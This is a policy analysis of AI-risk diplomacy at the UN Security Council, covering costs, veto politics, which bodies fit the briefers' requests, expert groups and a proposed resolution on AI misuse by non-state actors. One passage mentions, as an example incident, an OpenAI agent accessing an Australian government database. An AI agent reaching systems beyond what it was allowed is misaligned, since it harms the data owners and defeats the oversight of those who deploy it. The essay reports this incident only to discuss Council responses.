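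This benefit does not require a text, so it needs its own calculation. Suppose there is a 10% chance that an AI emergency reaches the Council in the next five years, and a 1% chance that the group's preparation then improves the response. The combined chance is 1 in 1,000, four times that in the original example. If a better response is worth as much as the change in conduct, including this benefit lowers the break-even value from $2 billion to $400 million. These inputs are even more speculative than the earlier ones, and preparation loses value as elected members leave, but readiness could easily be worth more than the text.

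*Les Nations unies face aux puissances de l’intelligence artificielle* (Puel, 2026) reports the view of France's foreign minister, Jean-Noël Barrot, that the September meeting was the first stage of an international effort to regulate AI that will take time but is "irreversible." The 14 years between the first debate on small arms and the first resolution support his expectation of slow progress. But "irreversible" is too strong, because a resolution on climate change was vetoed after a similar wait, and Russia closed the North Korea panel after 15 years of work.

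A meeting costs the state that convenes it little money, since the diplomats, interpreters and chamber are already there. But an elected member can hold only a few signature events, so holding one on AI means giving up a meeting on another subject, perhaps a war where the Council has more influence.

The remaining argument for AI risk diplomacy at the Council is the size of the stakes, which are a reason to work on AI risk but do not show that the Council is the place to do it. Amodei told the Council that poorly managed AI "could be a risk to humanity as a whole." If so, even a tiny chance of helping could justify a large effort, but the same reasoning applies to safety research, national laws and talks between the United States and China.

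### The case against

Many objections to Council work start with the veto. *Trump calls AI oversight a 'globalist scheme'* (Roytburg, 2026) describes how American companies asked the Council for international rules in September, a day after their own president had rejected a "globalist scheme." The veto does not stop meetings, expert groups or joint statements by willing members. But these are the least likely to change what a reluctant government does, so avoiding the veto usually means accepting a weaker result.

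Another worry is that talk replaces action. A minister can present a speech on AI as an achievement, and a company can look responsible without changing its products. According to Stanciuc, Bengio acknowledged at the September briefing that many people suspect the companies' warnings are a marketing stunt, but he said independent experts had confirmed the behavior he described. None of the technology meetings clearly displaced a negotiation elsewhere. They more likely took staff time away from other work, especially in small missions and advocacy groups.

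Brazil's concern about treating AI too much as a security problem deserves more weight. When governments see a technology mainly as a threat, they tend to restrict exports and classify information, which can make it harder for poorer countries to get useful AI and for researchers to study accidents. The Stimson Center found that, at the September 2025 debate, developing countries repeatedly raised the fear of being left behind. A year later, Delangue warned the Council against fear-based narratives. The Council can reduce this danger by discussing particular incidents and misuse, which Brazil accepts, and leaving general AI rules to other bodies.

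Advocates can also work in many other forums. Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* describes a crowded summer of 2026, with China still building support for its proposed World AI Cooperation Organization. In the same period, the EU postponed its AI Act's obligations for high-risk systems by 16 months. That decision probably affected companies' legal duties more than any Council statement would, so an advocate with access in Brussels may have had a better use for $500,000.

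Groups of willing states can also act without the Council. France's AI summit in February 2025 endorsed a declaration on keeping human control of weapons that use AI, according to Security Council Report's *September 2025 Monthly Forecast* (2025). A coalition text can be more specific than a Council statement because it doesn't need Russian or American consent, but the states whose conduct matters most may not sign it.

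### Which body could deliver what the briefers asked for

The four people who briefed the Council in September 2026 made at least nine distinct requests. Xinhua gives the fullest account of them. The table shows which body seems best placed to meet each request.

| Request | Who asked | Best-placed body | What the Council could add |
|---|---|---|---|
| A common definition of an AI incident | Bengio | The Assembly, with advice from its scientific panel | Use the definition in its own meetings |
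| Incident reporting | All four, in different forms | Washington and Beijing first, then the Assembly | Discuss the most serious cases |
| Secure channels for sharing vulnerabilities | Altman | Washington and Beijing | Little |
| Common standards for testing frontier models | Altman, Amodei | Washington and Beijing, then the Assembly | Little |
| A ban on using AI to develop biological weapons | Amodei | The Council or a treaty conference | A rule binding every state |
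| Evaluation and verification of commitments | Amodei | A treaty conference, once the US and China agree | Respond to serious violations |
| Agreements on AI that is safe by design | Bengio | A treaty conference | Political support |
| Licensing of frontier AI | Bengio | Washington and Beijing, through national law | Little |
| Mandatory sharing of AI agents' full activity logs | Delangue | Washington, through national law | Little |

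The Council is a leading candidate for only one of the nine, and much of the law for that one already exists. The 1972 Biological Weapons Convention forbids its parties to develop biological weapons by any method, and resolution 1540 requires every state to prohibit non-state actors from doing so. A new ban would add to these only if it required specific steps from developers, such as testing models for dangerous biological knowledge before release.

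All four briefers wanted some form of incident reporting, and the US-China channel is the most promising place to begin. Only two governments would have to agree, and they oversee most of the leading developers. But other countries may not hear about an incident that affects them. The Assembly could eventually extend the system to every state, as it did with the directory of contacts for cyber incidents. That directory opened nine years after it was proposed, so waiting for an Assembly system would leave a long gap.

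Licensing, testing rules and the sharing of logs depend on governments that can inspect a company and penalize it. The Council could order states to pass laws requiring these measures, but only if the United States and China let it. If those two governments were willing, they could pass the laws themselves. Campaigners for any of these measures should therefore start in national capitals and treat a Council speech as publicity.

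### Cheaper options at the Council

The NYU Center on International Cooperation concludes that a dedicated Council body or agenda item on AI would need more agreement among the permanent members than exists. It recommends adapting existing tools instead. Security Council Report makes similar proposals, most of which need no vote.

The informal expert group on technology is the most promising option, because interested members have already set it up. It first met on 18 November 2026, according to Global Issues, nearly eight months after Security Council Report recommended creating one. The model was the group on the protection of civilians, which has met since 2009, mainly before the Council renews a mission's mandate. UN officials tell members about the main dangers to civilians in the country where the mission operates, and members can use the information in the negotiations that follow.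 The technology group could hold similar briefings before the Council renews a sanctions regime or a peacekeeping mandate. Its chairs could also circulate a summary without attributing views to any government, which would spare them from negotiating the wording.

The group would be easy to evaluate by comparing new mandates it discussed with those it did not. If only the ones it discussed start to mention particular AI risks soon after its meetings, that would be better evidence of an effect than the technology debates have produced so far. If this has not happened after two or three years, members should spend their time on something else.

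A record of agreed wording would take even less work, since Security Council Report has already compiled a preliminary version. It would help drafters who want to mention drones or terrorists' use of the internet, but it would be of little use for AI at first, because none of the compiled texts mentions AI. The first explicit reference to AI in a Council text would therefore be more valuable than it might seem from its wording.

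Regular briefings are harder to arrange. One member's objection was enough to remove an annual briefing on science from the 2024 statement. A few interested members could get around such an objection by agreeing to hold an AI meeting every year during one of their presidencies. Ireland, Kenya and Mexico set a precedent in August 2021, when they announced commitments on women, peace and security before their consecutive presidencies. More than 20 current and former Council members have since endorsed the commitments. Security Council Report found that members had carried them out unevenly, but the initiative continued after the three states that began it left the Council.

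Under a similar plan for technology, each participating presidency would leave a short note for the next on what had worked. The notes would help with one of the Council's main weaknesses on the subject, which is that it loses knowledge when elected members leave. A useful annual briefing would cover what had changed since the last one and which missions those changes affected, while another general debate on the promise and danger of AI would add little.

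Meetings on individual incidents could be more useful than general ones. Security Council Report suggests several formats, including a closed dialogue with officials from the states concerned. After an OpenAI agent accessed an Australian government database, for example, members could have invited Australian and American officials to explain what happened and whom they had warned. Such an accident may be easier to discuss than a cyberattack because no government is accused of ordering it. The developer's home state might still resist, since the discussion could lead to demands for regulation.

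The Secretary-General could also ask to brief members in closed consultations if a technological threat affected a UN mission. Two senior UN officials did something similar in October 2023, when peacekeepers were having trouble withdrawing from Mali. But members can only discuss incidents they know about, and Barrot wrote that it would be naive to think governments had heard of every AI incident. This is another reason to put incident reporting before new Council meetings.

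Security Council Report also proposes that the Assembly ask the Secretary-General how the Assembly and the Council could work together on cyber threats. The precedent is discouraging. The Council made a similar request on small arms in 2001 and received recommendations the next year. In 2005 the Secretary-General reported that there was still "no structured interaction" between the two bodies, and states never set up the committee he then suggested. Such a request is easy to make, but it probably deserves less effort than the expert group.

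### A resolution 1540 for AI

Morocco's idea of a measure like resolution 1540, aimed at terrorists and other non-state actors with AI, is the most ambitious of these options. It could have real effects because it would require states to pass laws, and a committee could check whether they had. Morocco is not on the Council, so a member would have to sponsor the draft.

A ban on helping terrorists use AI to build weapons would be fairly simple to write because it would depend on the purpose of the help, but controls on the technology itself would be much harder. Resolution 1540 covers materials and equipment that governments can count and lock up, whereas anyone can copy an openly published AI model. The leading developers are also non-state actors, so a broad rule against giving such actors powerful AI would make little sense. The draft would have to name prohibited uses and perhaps require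 safeguards for the most dangerous capabilities.

The politics are difficult, but agreement is possible. China has asked the Council to prioritize the misuse of AI by terrorists and criminals, and a narrow rule need not create the central oversight that the United States rejects. Russia has agreed to many resolutions on terrorism, so it might accept such a rule more readily than a general text on AI. The most likely reason for a veto would be a committee with the power to question states about their AI companies.

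A binding resolution can be worth attempting even if it is unlikely to be adopted. If it has a 1% chance of adoption instead of 10%, but a 50% chance of changing conduct instead of 5%, and the chance that the effort made the difference is still 5%, the overall chance is again 1 in 4,000. The change would probably be worth more because it would reach more countries, though national laws might follow slowly, as they did after resolution 1540.

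Like resolution 1540, an AI version is most likely to pass after a shock, when there may be little time to settle definitions. A government could prepare a short draft now, test it privately with American and Chinese lawyers, and keep it ready. This would cost far less than a $500,000 campaign.
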